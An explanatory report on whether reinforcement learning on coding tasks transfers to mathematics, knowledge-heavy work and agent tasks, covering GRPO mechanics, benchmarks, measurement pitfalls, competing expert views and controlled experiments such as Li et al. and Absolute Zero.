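# Does reinforcement learning on code improve language models at other tasks?

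## How coding RL works and how transfer is measured

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing and code, which produces a base model. They usually then train it to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces an instruct model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

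Coding RL is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for writing code that does what the task asked, usually as checked by automated tests. Programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the work. Models have become much better at programming since laboratories began using coding RL, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes them better at algebra, medical questions or dealing with an airline's customers. Their experiments are hard to interpret without some idea of what one training step does and what it takes to show that practice at one skill changed another.

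### One training step

In each training step, the model makes several attempts at each task. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a step covers 32 questions and the model writes 16 answers to each, or 512 in total. If the question is a competition programming problem, a compiler runs each answer against tests prepared beforehand. No person reads the program, and the reasoning that led to it does not affect whether it passes. The resulting score is called an execution reward, a term that also covers scores based on the final state of the environment the model worked in.

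The next operation compares the attempts with one another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* and in many of the open experiments on transfer, gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root gets a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026)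 lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on.

The update then raises the probability of everything in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of everything in the failing ones. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt carries the same advantage, so a needless comment in a correct program gets as much credit as the idea that made it work. It takes many groups of attempts for such accidents to average out and for the habits that go with passing tests to build up. A clipping rule keeps each step small. Once the probability of a passage has moved far enough from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

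The update changes the same network that does algebra and answers letters, and nothing in this arithmetic is specific to programming. So coding RL could in principle improve, harm or have no effect on the network's performance on other tasks.

An attempt's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). With 1 pass in 8 instead of 2, the lone success would get +2.65 and each failure only −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. When all the attempts fail, or all pass, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect. This is common on difficult tasks. If a model passes a task 10% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group get the same result 43% of the time; at a 5% pass rate, the figure is 66%. This calculation, from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on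 Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), implies that in pass-or-fail training a model learns mostly from tasks it can already sometimes do.

### Short problems and long tasks

In the simplest kind of coding RL, the model writes one self-contained program to solve a problem. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 12,000 such problems, about 2,000 of them from the practice site LeetCode. The models made 5 attempts at each problem. Each program ran for up to 30 seconds in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for untrusted programs, and received a reward of 1 or 0.

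In agentic coding RL, the model works on a task over many steps instead of giving a single answer. It reads files, runs commands, edits a repository and uses the output to decide what to do next. It does this inside a harness, the program that supplies its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes training on single responses as a one-step decision problem, in which the prompt is the whole situation and the episode ends when the model answers. Agentic training involves many steps, the model observes only part of the environment, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Rewards can also arrive during the episode as well as at the end.

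Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, the company that supplied the tasks, used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model received a real repository and a request for a change. Hidden "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code, checked the new behaviour, and "pass-to-pass" tests checked that existing behaviour still worked. The other 700 tasks required a deliverable in a command-line environment, and hidden scripts inspected what the model left there. The model made 8 attempts at each task.

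Their reward gives partial credit instead of a plain pass or fail. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, so attempts in a group can still be ranked when none satisfies all 12. But an attempt that satisfies all 12 and breaks 1 of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns zero. Other designs compute the reward without running the code. For example, SWE-RL, an earlier project, rewarded similarity to a known patch.

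"Coding RL" covers different kinds of practice. In a 30-second puzzle, a model practices planning an algorithm, while in a repository session it also practices finding information, recovering from errors and recognizing when the job is finished. A result from one kind is weak evidence about the other, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating the two as the same.

### Four things that coding RL might change

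Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of task has on performance at another kind. It can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers call tasks of the trained kind in-domain and all others out-of-domain, but the out-of-domain category is too broad to support a useful conclusion.

Mathematics and logic are the tasks most similar to programming, since they also have exact answers and strict steps. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes mathematics and code together as structured reasoning, and contrasts them with knowledge-heavy questions in medicine, law and finance. Those questions usually have a correct answer, but reaching it takes facts about the world and some interpretation of loosely connected statements. Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or producing a piece of writing, have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge the responses.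 *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) treats these tasks separately from those with checkable answers. Its experiments support this separation, since gains did not transfer equally in both directions. Agent work outside software resembles agentic coding in that the model uses tools over many steps, but the product is a rebooked flight or a corrected spreadsheet rather than code.

A handful of benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, recur in the evidence.

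- MATH500 consists of 500 competition mathematics problems, which the team behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) drew at random from the test set of a larger collection called MATH.
- AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, with 30 problems in each year's set. "AIME24" means the 2024 problems.
- SWE-bench, from *SWE-bench* (2023), asks a model to fix 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories, and tests decide whether the patch works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that professional developers vetted, as *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) recounts.
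- Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks such as training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the parts of each: an instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. Versions 3 and 4 are harder, so a score means little without the version number.
- τ²-Bench, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, puts the model in the role of a customer-service agent, with 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. Another model plays the customer, who in the telecom tasks can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone.
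- MCP-Universe has 231 tasks on 11 real tool servers, in areas from maps to financial analysis. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, built it around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools.
- Toolathlon spans 32 applications and 604 tools in 108 tasks, and a dedicated script checks the result of each one. It comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*.

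MCP-Universe and Toolathlon are closer to programming than their reputation as general tests of tool use suggests. In MCP-Universe, 33 of the 231 tasks concern managing code repositories on GitHub, so a model that went from solving none of those to solving all of them would gain 14 points overall without improving in any other area. One Toolathlon task has the agent run students' Python files and enter their grades. Of the three benchmarks, τ²-Bench is the cleanest test of work outside software.

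### Putting a number on transfer

The basic measure is the change in a model's score after coding RL. The score is usually pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt. A related score, pass@k, is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. To compare runs of different strength, researchers can divide the gain outside coding by the gain in coding. For example, suppose coding RL raises a model's coding score from 40% to 60% and its mathematics score from 50% to 54%. The gains are 20 and 4 percentage points, so the transfer ratio is 4/20, or 0.2.

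Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a version of this ratio to study transfer out of mathematics. Their Transferability Index uses relative gains instead of point gains, averages them over the benchmarks in each group, and multiplies the ratio by 100. In the invented example, where coding is the trained skill, coding rises by 50% of its starting value and mathematics by 8%, so the index is 16, compared with 20 if it used point gains. The difference is small here but large in some other cases.

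One of their models, which learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning, has an index of +741.5 for other kinds of reasoning. Nearly all of that comes from one benchmark of planning questions, where training raised the score from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without that benchmark, the index is about −25, because two of the remaining three scores fell. On tasks that need little reasoning, the same model has an index of −250.2, while a sister model has −41.2. Yet the sister model's average on those tasks fell further, from 45.7% to 21.1%, while the first model's fell to 29.0%. The sister model has the better index only because its mathematics improved far more, and the index divides by that improvement. A ratio is a reasonable summary when the in-domain gain is large and the starting scores are not close to zero. Otherwise, it is much safer to report the separate scores in points.

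### Why the starting checkpoint matters

Researchers can study transfer without training any models by downloading released models and comparing each with its predecessor. Such studies are observational, because the researchers don't control how the models were trained. Hu and colleagues studied 18 models this way. Five had undergone RL on code alone, and another four on code and mathematics together. If one of those four improved at mathematics, nobody can tell whether the training on code contributed. Even the five code-only models differ in size, algorithm, training data and length of training.

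To get around the problem, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled study. They trained three copies of one small model from the same starting checkpoint, the exact version from which a run begins. One copy trained only on mathematics, one only on code and one only on knowledge-heavy questions, with 40,000 problems each. The algorithm and main settings were the same, so a consistent difference among the copies has to come from the data. Huan and colleagues instead isolated the training method, by training the same base model on the same mathematics questions once with RL and twice with supervised fine-tuning.

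Many coding RL papers report a single run with scores before and after. This shows that the run changed the model, but not that code in particular was responsible, since the same number of steps on geometry might have done as much. Only a parallel run on other material can show whether code made the difference. Such runs cost money, so the cleanest comparisons tend to use small models. Hu and colleagues' main runs used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Huan and colleagues' used one with 14 billion. Extending their findings to models a hundred times larger is an educated guess.

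A model's score before training can vary from one evaluation to another. Mehta and colleagues tested their model before training it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 requests for new software features, and it solved 26.5%. The public leaderboard listed 31.0% for the same checkpoint in the same harness, a difference of five tasks. Mehta and colleagues used the higher figure as their baseline, which makes their reported gain smaller.

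### How scores mislead

Small test sets are the most common problem in measuring transfer. AIME24 has 30 questions, so the score from a single run can only change in steps of 3.33 points. After coding RL, the instruct model of Li, Pan and colleagues went from 13.33% to 16.67% and their base model went from 10.00% to 6.67%, a difference of one question in each case. If all 30 questions were equally hard for a model that solves 13% of them on average, chance alone would give its score a standard deviation of about 6 points. Hu and colleagues ran AIME 16 times per model, which removes most of the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation due to which 30 questions were chosen. Another remedy is to pool results from several test sets. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 very long software projects, Mehta and colleagues' model went from 1 solved to 5, a gain of 20 points that rests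 on four projects. They relied on a combined test over five independent task sets, where the improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Answer formats can produce gains and losses that have little to do with ability. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a correct answer earned 1.0 and correct formatting added 0.2, and rewards rose sharply at the start of training because the models were learning the format. When Li, Pan and colleagues investigated why their code-trained base model did worse on most other tasks, they found that it formatted its answers inconsistently, so the scoring program could not always extract them. They also found that testing a model with a different prompt template from the one used in training could severely lower its scores. A base model is especially prone to these problems because it has not yet been taught how to format an answer, so a drop after coding RL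 may mean only that it has learned the wrong format.

Overlap between training and test data makes a model look more capable than it is. Hu and colleagues removed from their training sets anything that appeared in the tests. Mehta and colleagues compared every training task with all six of their benchmarks and found no overlap, and four of the six came out after the training tasks were complete. These checks cover the RL data but cannot cover the far larger body of text on which the starting model trained, much of which comes from the same public websites as the benchmarks.

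The tests may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. That is roughly 80 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, enough to hide a real improvement when scores are already high. Bad tests do more damage in a training set, because a correct program that fails one gets a negative advantage, and the update makes the model less likely to produce that program.

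## Three views of what coding RL teaches

Coding RL strengthens everything a model did on the way to a passing program, and people who disagree about transfer mostly disagree about what that includes. On the general-skills view, the model mostly learns problem-solving skills that would be as useful in accounting as in programming: planning, breaking a job into parts, checking the result and recovering from mistakes. On the narrow-gains view, it mostly learns the reasoning patterns and tools of the training tasks, so little carries over to different tasks. On the breadth view, transfer depends on the variety of the training environments, so training on code alone gives narrow gains, and adding many other kinds of task makes them broad.

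Writers don't always fit into one of these positions. Some of the best arguments for general skills come from writers who don't think coding practice is enough, and the most prominent defender of breadth accepts that generalization may turn out to be incomplete.

### The case that the skills are general

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most useful list of the general skills that coding RL could teach, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They write for Mechanize, which builds RL environments, and propose an exercise called replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program, such as a 10,000-line encryption tool, and must write one that behaves identically. To succeed, it must read the instructions exactly, carry them out without slips, notice its earlier errors, and keep working when a version only looks good enough. Other tasks need these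 skills too. A long program also gives the model many chances to make mistakes, so the attempts that pass should tend to be those in which it checked its work, and RL then makes checking more likely.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that RL can teach a skill this general. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a research post from 2025, describes a model that had to predict the output of invented functions applied to a string of characters. When the training problems required combining functions, the model learned to do so and could then solve more complex problems. The skill also transferred to different tasks, provided the model had already learned their elementary steps in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They first trained a network on primitive rewrites of symbols, then trained it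 with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right.

Both experiments used artificial tasks so that the researchers could know what the model had seen before, and neither shows that real programming has the same effect. But the condition about elementary steps makes the general-skills view more precise. If a model learns from code how to break up a problem, it should get better at algebra, because it already learned the rules of algebra in pretraining. It should gain much less on a medical question that depends on a drug interaction it never learned.

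Coding also gives a model a way to do other work. A script can sort invoices, clean up survey data or fill in a spreadsheet. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Use shifted toward deploying and running code, analyzing data and writing documents that contain no code. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%.

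These figures describe what people ask the agent to do, but they can't show that coding RL made it able to do those things. Sorting invoices with a script also doesn't require transfer in the strict sense, because the model is still writing code. Using code for other kinds of work may matter a great deal commercially, but it doesn't help with tasks where scripts aren't useful, such as responding to an airline customer who wants a refund that the rules don't allow.

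The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view is perhaps better evidence, because he doubts that RL on checkable tasks will produce human-like generality. Yet in the Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he credits such training with producing agents that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and keep going when they get stuck. He is describing RL in many environments, though, not just coding. Barnett and colleagues themselves also warn that a sophisticated coder may not be competent at management or at planning outside software.

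### The case that gains stay close to the training tasks

The best-known illustration of the narrow-gains view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guessed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, "but even more", because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate variations on them.

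Sutskever's comparison is a good reason not to infer broad ability from a high coding score after heavy drilling, but it doesn't show how much the drilling helps with other work. The student who needed only 100 hours was more gifted from the start (Sutskever says this student has "it"), and that alone would explain the better career. To find out whether the 10,000 hours made the drilled student any better at other work, one would have to compare that student with the same person before the drilling.

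His other remarks bear more directly on transfer. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains. He offers two possible explanations. The first, which he calls the more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded and narrowly focused. If so, coding RL could make models worse at other tasks. The second is that developers take inspiration for their training environments from the evaluations they want to do well on. Combined with poor generalization, this would produce models that do better on evaluations than in actual use. It would also make transfer harder to study in released models. If a developer trained a model on tasks that resemble a customer-service benchmark, a higher score on that benchmark may have nothing to do with coding RL.

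Jerry Tworek, who led the development of OpenAI's o1, o3 and Codex before leaving the company, holds a similar view, though it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he thinks that RL can improve a model at practically any skill that developers train directly, but that performance outside the training distribution is "probably not that great". He allows that generalization might still emerge as RL scales up, but he leans toward the view that the field needs something new.

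If training improves mainly the tasks practiced and similar ones, models should progress most where they can practice. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says verifiability best predicts which tasks AI will master. A model can practice a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive a score. Patel adds in the June essay that checkable results aren't enough. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet computer use has improved more slowly than coding. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all practiced the same checkout on its site. Patel calls the property that computer use lacks "grindability".

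Models needed separate training to shop online, which is fair evidence against the general-skills view, because general problem solving learned from coding RL should have carried over. But Patel also gives two other causes for the slow progress in computer use. Pretraining includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. A model could therefore plan a purchase very well and still misread the screen. Whether progress has been slow also depends on the comparison. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in February 2026 that scores on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld had climbed from perhaps 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. He was quoting the figures from memory.

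A more theoretical argument starts from how little a model learns from each attempt. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only about half a bit if the model passes one time in ten, even when the attempt is many thousands of words long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift to RL has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. So little information can't teach a model medicine, but it could still have broad effects. "Run the program before you say it works" is a very short lesson, and some version of it applies to most kinds of work. Patel sees the small updates as an advantage because they change only what is needed to get the outcome right, which leaves other knowledge mostly intact.

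*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) gives a more mechanical reason to expect narrow gains. In the usual harness, the prompt at every step contains the whole history of the session, including each file the model has read, each command and each error message. The prompt soon becomes longer and stranger than anything in training, and the model has to produce the right next action for exactly that kind of prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that training in a coding agent therefore transfers poorly to a new harness or environment, and that every new domain will need its own data, even when the model can already do each part of the work.

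To test a way around the problem, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, both without a harness and in several different ones. In a harness called the Recursive Language Model, the long material stays outside the prompt, and the model writes code that passes pieces of it to new language model calls. In one experiment, they trained the model to find texts with a similar writing style, then tested it on finding analogous mathematics problems. In another, they trained it to detect stances in Twitter posts, then tested it on finding errors in language model transcripts. Without a harness, the model improved on its training tasks but generalized poorly to the new ones. In the recursive harness, its scores on the new tasks rose along with its training scores.

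These weren't software tasks, so they can't show how far training on repositories transfers. But they do complicate the narrow-gains view, because training transferred to new subjects as long as the new task broke into parts in the same way and each call to the model looked familiar. The experiments with strings and symbols may have worked so well for the same reason, since their steps are short and the model already knows them, which is seldom true of real agent work.

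### The case for breadth

Amodei's argument for breadth comes from the history of pretraining. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text (fan fiction, as he remembers it), and that getting better at such text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages linked from Reddit and began to generalize. He recalls giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it complete the pattern with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. He believes RL is following the same path. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to broader training that includes code, and are now adding many other tasks.

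Amodei also said "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them is already visible. He gave no figures, and he has a commercial interest in the answer. But he did specify how he might be wrong. Models could master everything a computer can check and carry much of that ability over to other work, yet still fail at some of it. His examples of the uncertain part were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel.

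Patel objected that coding may have advanced quickly for a reason that other jobs don't share. A codebase records nearly everything a newcomer needs to know, and a model can read it in minutes. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because reading can then replace months of learning on the job when the information is available. Both could be right, in which case a good coding agent would do well first in jobs that leave thorough written records, and badly in jobs where most of the knowledge is in people's heads.

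The comparison with pretraining has a practical weakness. GPT-2's training text already existed on the web, but someone has to build every RL environment. Barnett and colleagues estimated how much work this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each is about six years of continuous human work. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An RL stage a thousand times larger would be comparable in computation to the pretraining of the largest models, and with the same training methods it would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They conclude that the total is probably on the order of 10,000 years, similar to their estimate of the labour that went into the video game *GTA V*.

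Mechanize's way of producing so much material is replication training, since the internet is full of finished programs to copy. Ten thousand replicated programs are ten thousand environments, and they can cover accounting, music and chemistry, but every one of them rewards an exact match with a specification. Code can supply most of the breadth a model needs if variety of subject matter is enough, but not if the model also has to practice with vague goals, slow feedback and people who change their minds. Amodei's "many other tasks" and Mechanize's replicated software therefore rest on different assumptions about breadth, although both draw on the same comparison with pretraining.

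In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that the laboratories are betting on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments, and he calls the outcome an open empirical question. He has doubts about work that nobody can replay in a data centre, such as building a company or winning an election, where results take months or years. Amodei has said that models may do worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, though he adds that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was discussing the length of text a model can handle, not its ability to plan. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence. After training on short tasks, their model without a harness struggled with longer versions of the same tasks, but in the recursive harness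 it coped with versions 2 to 64 times as long.

### What spending on environments shows

Patel bases another argument for narrow gains on what AI companies buy. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points to a supply chain of firms that build environments for teaching models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. People don't have to practice every program they might one day use. He reasons that if the labs expected their models to pick up such skills on their own, they wouldn't pay for this training, so they must expect generalization to stay poor.

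Prices help to test this. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for a newsletter published by the research organization Epoch AI. They report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. They also cite Mechanize's estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training.

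Suppose that direct training would raise a model's success at some office program by *g* points if nothing had transferred from code, and that transfer has already supplied a share *t* of that gain. If each point is worth *v* dollars to the developer and the training costs *c* dollars, the purchase makes sense whenever

(1 − *t*) × *g* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a replica costs $300,000, its 500 tasks cost $1,000 each, and computing adds $1.2 million, for a total of $2 million. Suppose also that the possible gain, *g*, is 40 points and each point is worth $1 million, an invented figure but a reasonable one for software that millions of people use. The purchase then pays for itself if it adds more than 2 points. The developer would therefore be right to buy even if transfer from code had already supplied almost 38 points, or nearly 95% of the possible gain. If a point were worth only $100,000, the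 purchase would have to add more than 20 points, and buying would imply that transfer had supplied less than half of the possible gain.

Heavy spending on training environments for Excel shows that transfer is incomplete, which hardly anyone disputes, but it is poor evidence of whether transfer is weak. Spending on an obscure program with few users would be much better evidence. Total spending on environments doesn't support Patel's argument much either. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion in 2026. These are different companies, but environments seem to cost little compared with computing. One person also told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A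 model that generalized very well would reach that rate sooner, so its developer would have to buy more tasks.

Patel anticipates part of this reply. He grants that it is efficient to train a model once to use common tools such as browsers and terminals, instead of having it relearn them for every customer. He argues, however, that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, which nobody can train in beforehand. That may well be true, but it concerns learning on the job, not transfer. Training on code could make a model much better at bookkeeping even if the model still forgot what a client told it a few days earlier.

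Amodei told Patel that Anthropic builds environments to get a wide range of data so that the model generalizes, as it did with text in pretraining, rather than to cover particular skills. If he is right, the amount spent on environments is consistent with both the narrow-gains view and the breadth view, and what the money buys matters more. The interviews by Barber and Denain contain mixed evidence on this. Demand is growing for office workflows such as expense reports and customer records, and one founder said that labs look for what is valuable and quantifiable, which sounds like a plan to cover particular skills. Another founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities, which implies that somebody is paying attention to transfer.

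### Where the views part

The three views disagree on six questions that experiments can at least partly answer. Some of the expectations below are inferred from each view's reasoning, because its holders have not commented on every point.

| Question | If the skills are general | If gains stay close to the training tasks | If breadth of training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does coding RL improve mathematics and logic? | Yes, and more so as coding improves | Only where the reasoning resembles that of the code tasks | A little; other subjects should add more than extra code |
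| Does RL create new ability or make better use of existing ability? | It creates new combinations of steps the model already knows | Mostly better use, on practiced kinds of task | New ability appears once training is varied enough |
| What happens to knowledge-heavy and open-ended work? | Some gain where the model already has the facts | No gain, or a loss if training makes the model single-minded | Little change from code alone |
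| Does agentic coding RL improve agent work outside software? | Yes, even with unfamiliar tools | Only where tools and steps resemble those of coding | Little from code alone, much from varied environments |
| Do working habits survive a change of harness? | Yes, because checking and recovery don't depend on the tools | Mostly not | Yes, if training used many harnesses |
| Does fast coding progress signal broad progress? | Yes, perhaps with a delay | No, it reflects how easy code is to practice | Only if developers widen the training as well |

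Training on code alone can provide evidence for or against the general-skills view, but it can't distinguish between the other two, because both predict little benefit from it. To distinguish between those, researchers have to add unrelated environments and then test the model on a kind of task that appears in none of them. The effect on agent work is the most contested, and the evidence published by the MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 developers points in opposite directions. For knowledge-heavy work, the best starting point is the controlled comparison by Hu and colleagues. A positive result would settle least in mathematics, because all three views allow for some improvement there and differ only on its size and limits.

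## Whether coding RL improves mathematics and logic

Coding RL can raise a model's mathematics score by more than 15 points or leave it unchanged. The gain seems to depend more on the starting checkpoint than on the code problems. Models with little earlier training in reasoning tend to gain the most, while those that already reason well gain less, and one of the strongest gained nothing. Fewer experiments cover logic puzzles, and in those, RL on code usually helps less than RL on mathematics.

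### The same code problems, two starting checkpoints

Li and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same 12,000 coding problems. They tested the models on MATH500, AIME24 and three puzzle-like tasks. In CountDown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, using each given number exactly once. In Knights-and-Knaves, every character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which characters lie. Zebra puzzles give clues about, for example, a row of houses, and the model must work out who lives where. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes a run trained on 10,000 mathematics problems for comparison.

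| | MATH500 | AIME24 | CountDown | Knights-and-Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.4 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| after code RL | 50.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| after mathematics RL | 76.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Instruct model | 69.0 | 13.3 | 24.4 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| after code RL | 72.0 | 16.7 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 32.1 |
| after mathematics RL | 72.6 | 10.0 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 29.7 |

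Training the instruct model on code raised its MATH500 score about as much as training it on mathematics did. But the rise with code, from 69.0% to 72.0%, is only 15 problems out of 500, or about one standard error if one treats the two tests as independent samples. Code training raised the Knights-and-Knaves score more, though mathematics training raised it twice as much as code did. The code results also come from a single checkpoint, after 240 training steps. In an appendix that follows the runs over time, Li and colleagues conclude that code data hurt mathematics performance, more so in the base model, so the instruct model's gain may not have lasted.

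After RL on code, the base model solved 28 fewer MATH500 problems and did worse on Knights-and-Knaves, but its score on Zebra puzzles rose from almost zero to 31.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's inconsistent answer formats, which they trace to the rigid structure of the code data.

Formats do seem to explain the jump in the base model's Zebra score from 0.3% to 31.2%, but here code training must have fixed a format problem instead of causing one. Every other training set also raised the score, to between 18% and 35%, and the instruct model scored 31.5% before any RL. When Li and colleagues took a base model they had trained on Knights-and-Knaves and changed only the template of the test prompt, its Zebra score dropped from 30.7% to 0.6%. A model that can solve nearly a third of these puzzles can therefore score close to zero because of the prompt, so the jump after code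 training probably has very little to do with logic learned from code.

The loss on MATH500 is harder to explain. Changing the template moved the Knights-and-Knaves model's score only between 68.4% and 72.8%, so this benchmark is less sensitive to format. Training on each of four other datasets, two of mathematics and two of puzzles, raised the base model's score by 10.8 to 19.6 points. Only code lowered it, so something about the code data was probably at fault. The harm disappeared when Li and colleagues combined code with mathematics or puzzles. Training on mathematics and code together gave an average of 47.2% over the three mathematics tests, against 47.5% for mathematics alone, and adding code to puzzles raised the average from 29.5% to 32.1%. These results are consistent with the model learning a bad answering habit from training only on code. Counting the correct answers that the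 grader couldn't read would show whether this is the cause, but Li and colleagues inferred it from looking at outputs.

On CountDown, the base model scored about 1%, mostly because it broke the rule about using every number once. Training on code lowered the score to 0.04%, but so did training on ordinary mathematics problems, so this result is not evidence against code in particular.

Another group trained a model on the same 12,000 coding problems, also starting from the instruct version. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model's MATH500 score fell from 76.4% to 74.0%, whereas Li and colleagues reported an increase after very similar training. The two papers' scores for the instruct model before this training also differ by 7.4 points, which is more than either reported effect. Li and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, while Zhao and colleagues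 always took the most probable next token, and the prompts may have differed as well. A change of 2 or 3 points in a model of this size is therefore not good evidence of transfer in either direction.

### Predicting what a program does

Zhao and colleagues compared six models that other groups had trained with coding RL, all of them variants of Qwen2.5-7B. Their average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.65 points, but the results differed by starting model. The four models that started from the instruct version changed by between −3.5 and +0.4 points. The two that started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with extra pretraining on code, gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, but from a starting average of 23.9%, well below the instruct version's 37.0%.

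The method that Zhao and colleagues propose did much better. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner, the model invents its own exercises. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The model then has to recover one missing part:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that would produce the given output.
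- In induction, it sees some examples and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For proposing an exercise, it earns 1 minus its success rate at solving that exercise, so one it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. An exercise it always solves therefore earns nothing, and the reward is also set to 0 for an exercise it never solves. This pushes the model to propose exercises that are hard but solvable.

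The training contained no mathematics problems, yet the mathematics average rose by 10.9 points for the base model and 15.2 for the Coder version. The Coder result is the better evidence because it can be compared with ordinary coding RL from the same checkpoint, which raised the average from 23.9% to 27.5% or 28.5%, while the new method raised it to 39.1%. The base model reached about 38.4%, only slightly above Alibaba's own instruct version, but RL on 8,500 mathematics problems took the same base model to 38.5%, so the invented code exercises improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics problems did.

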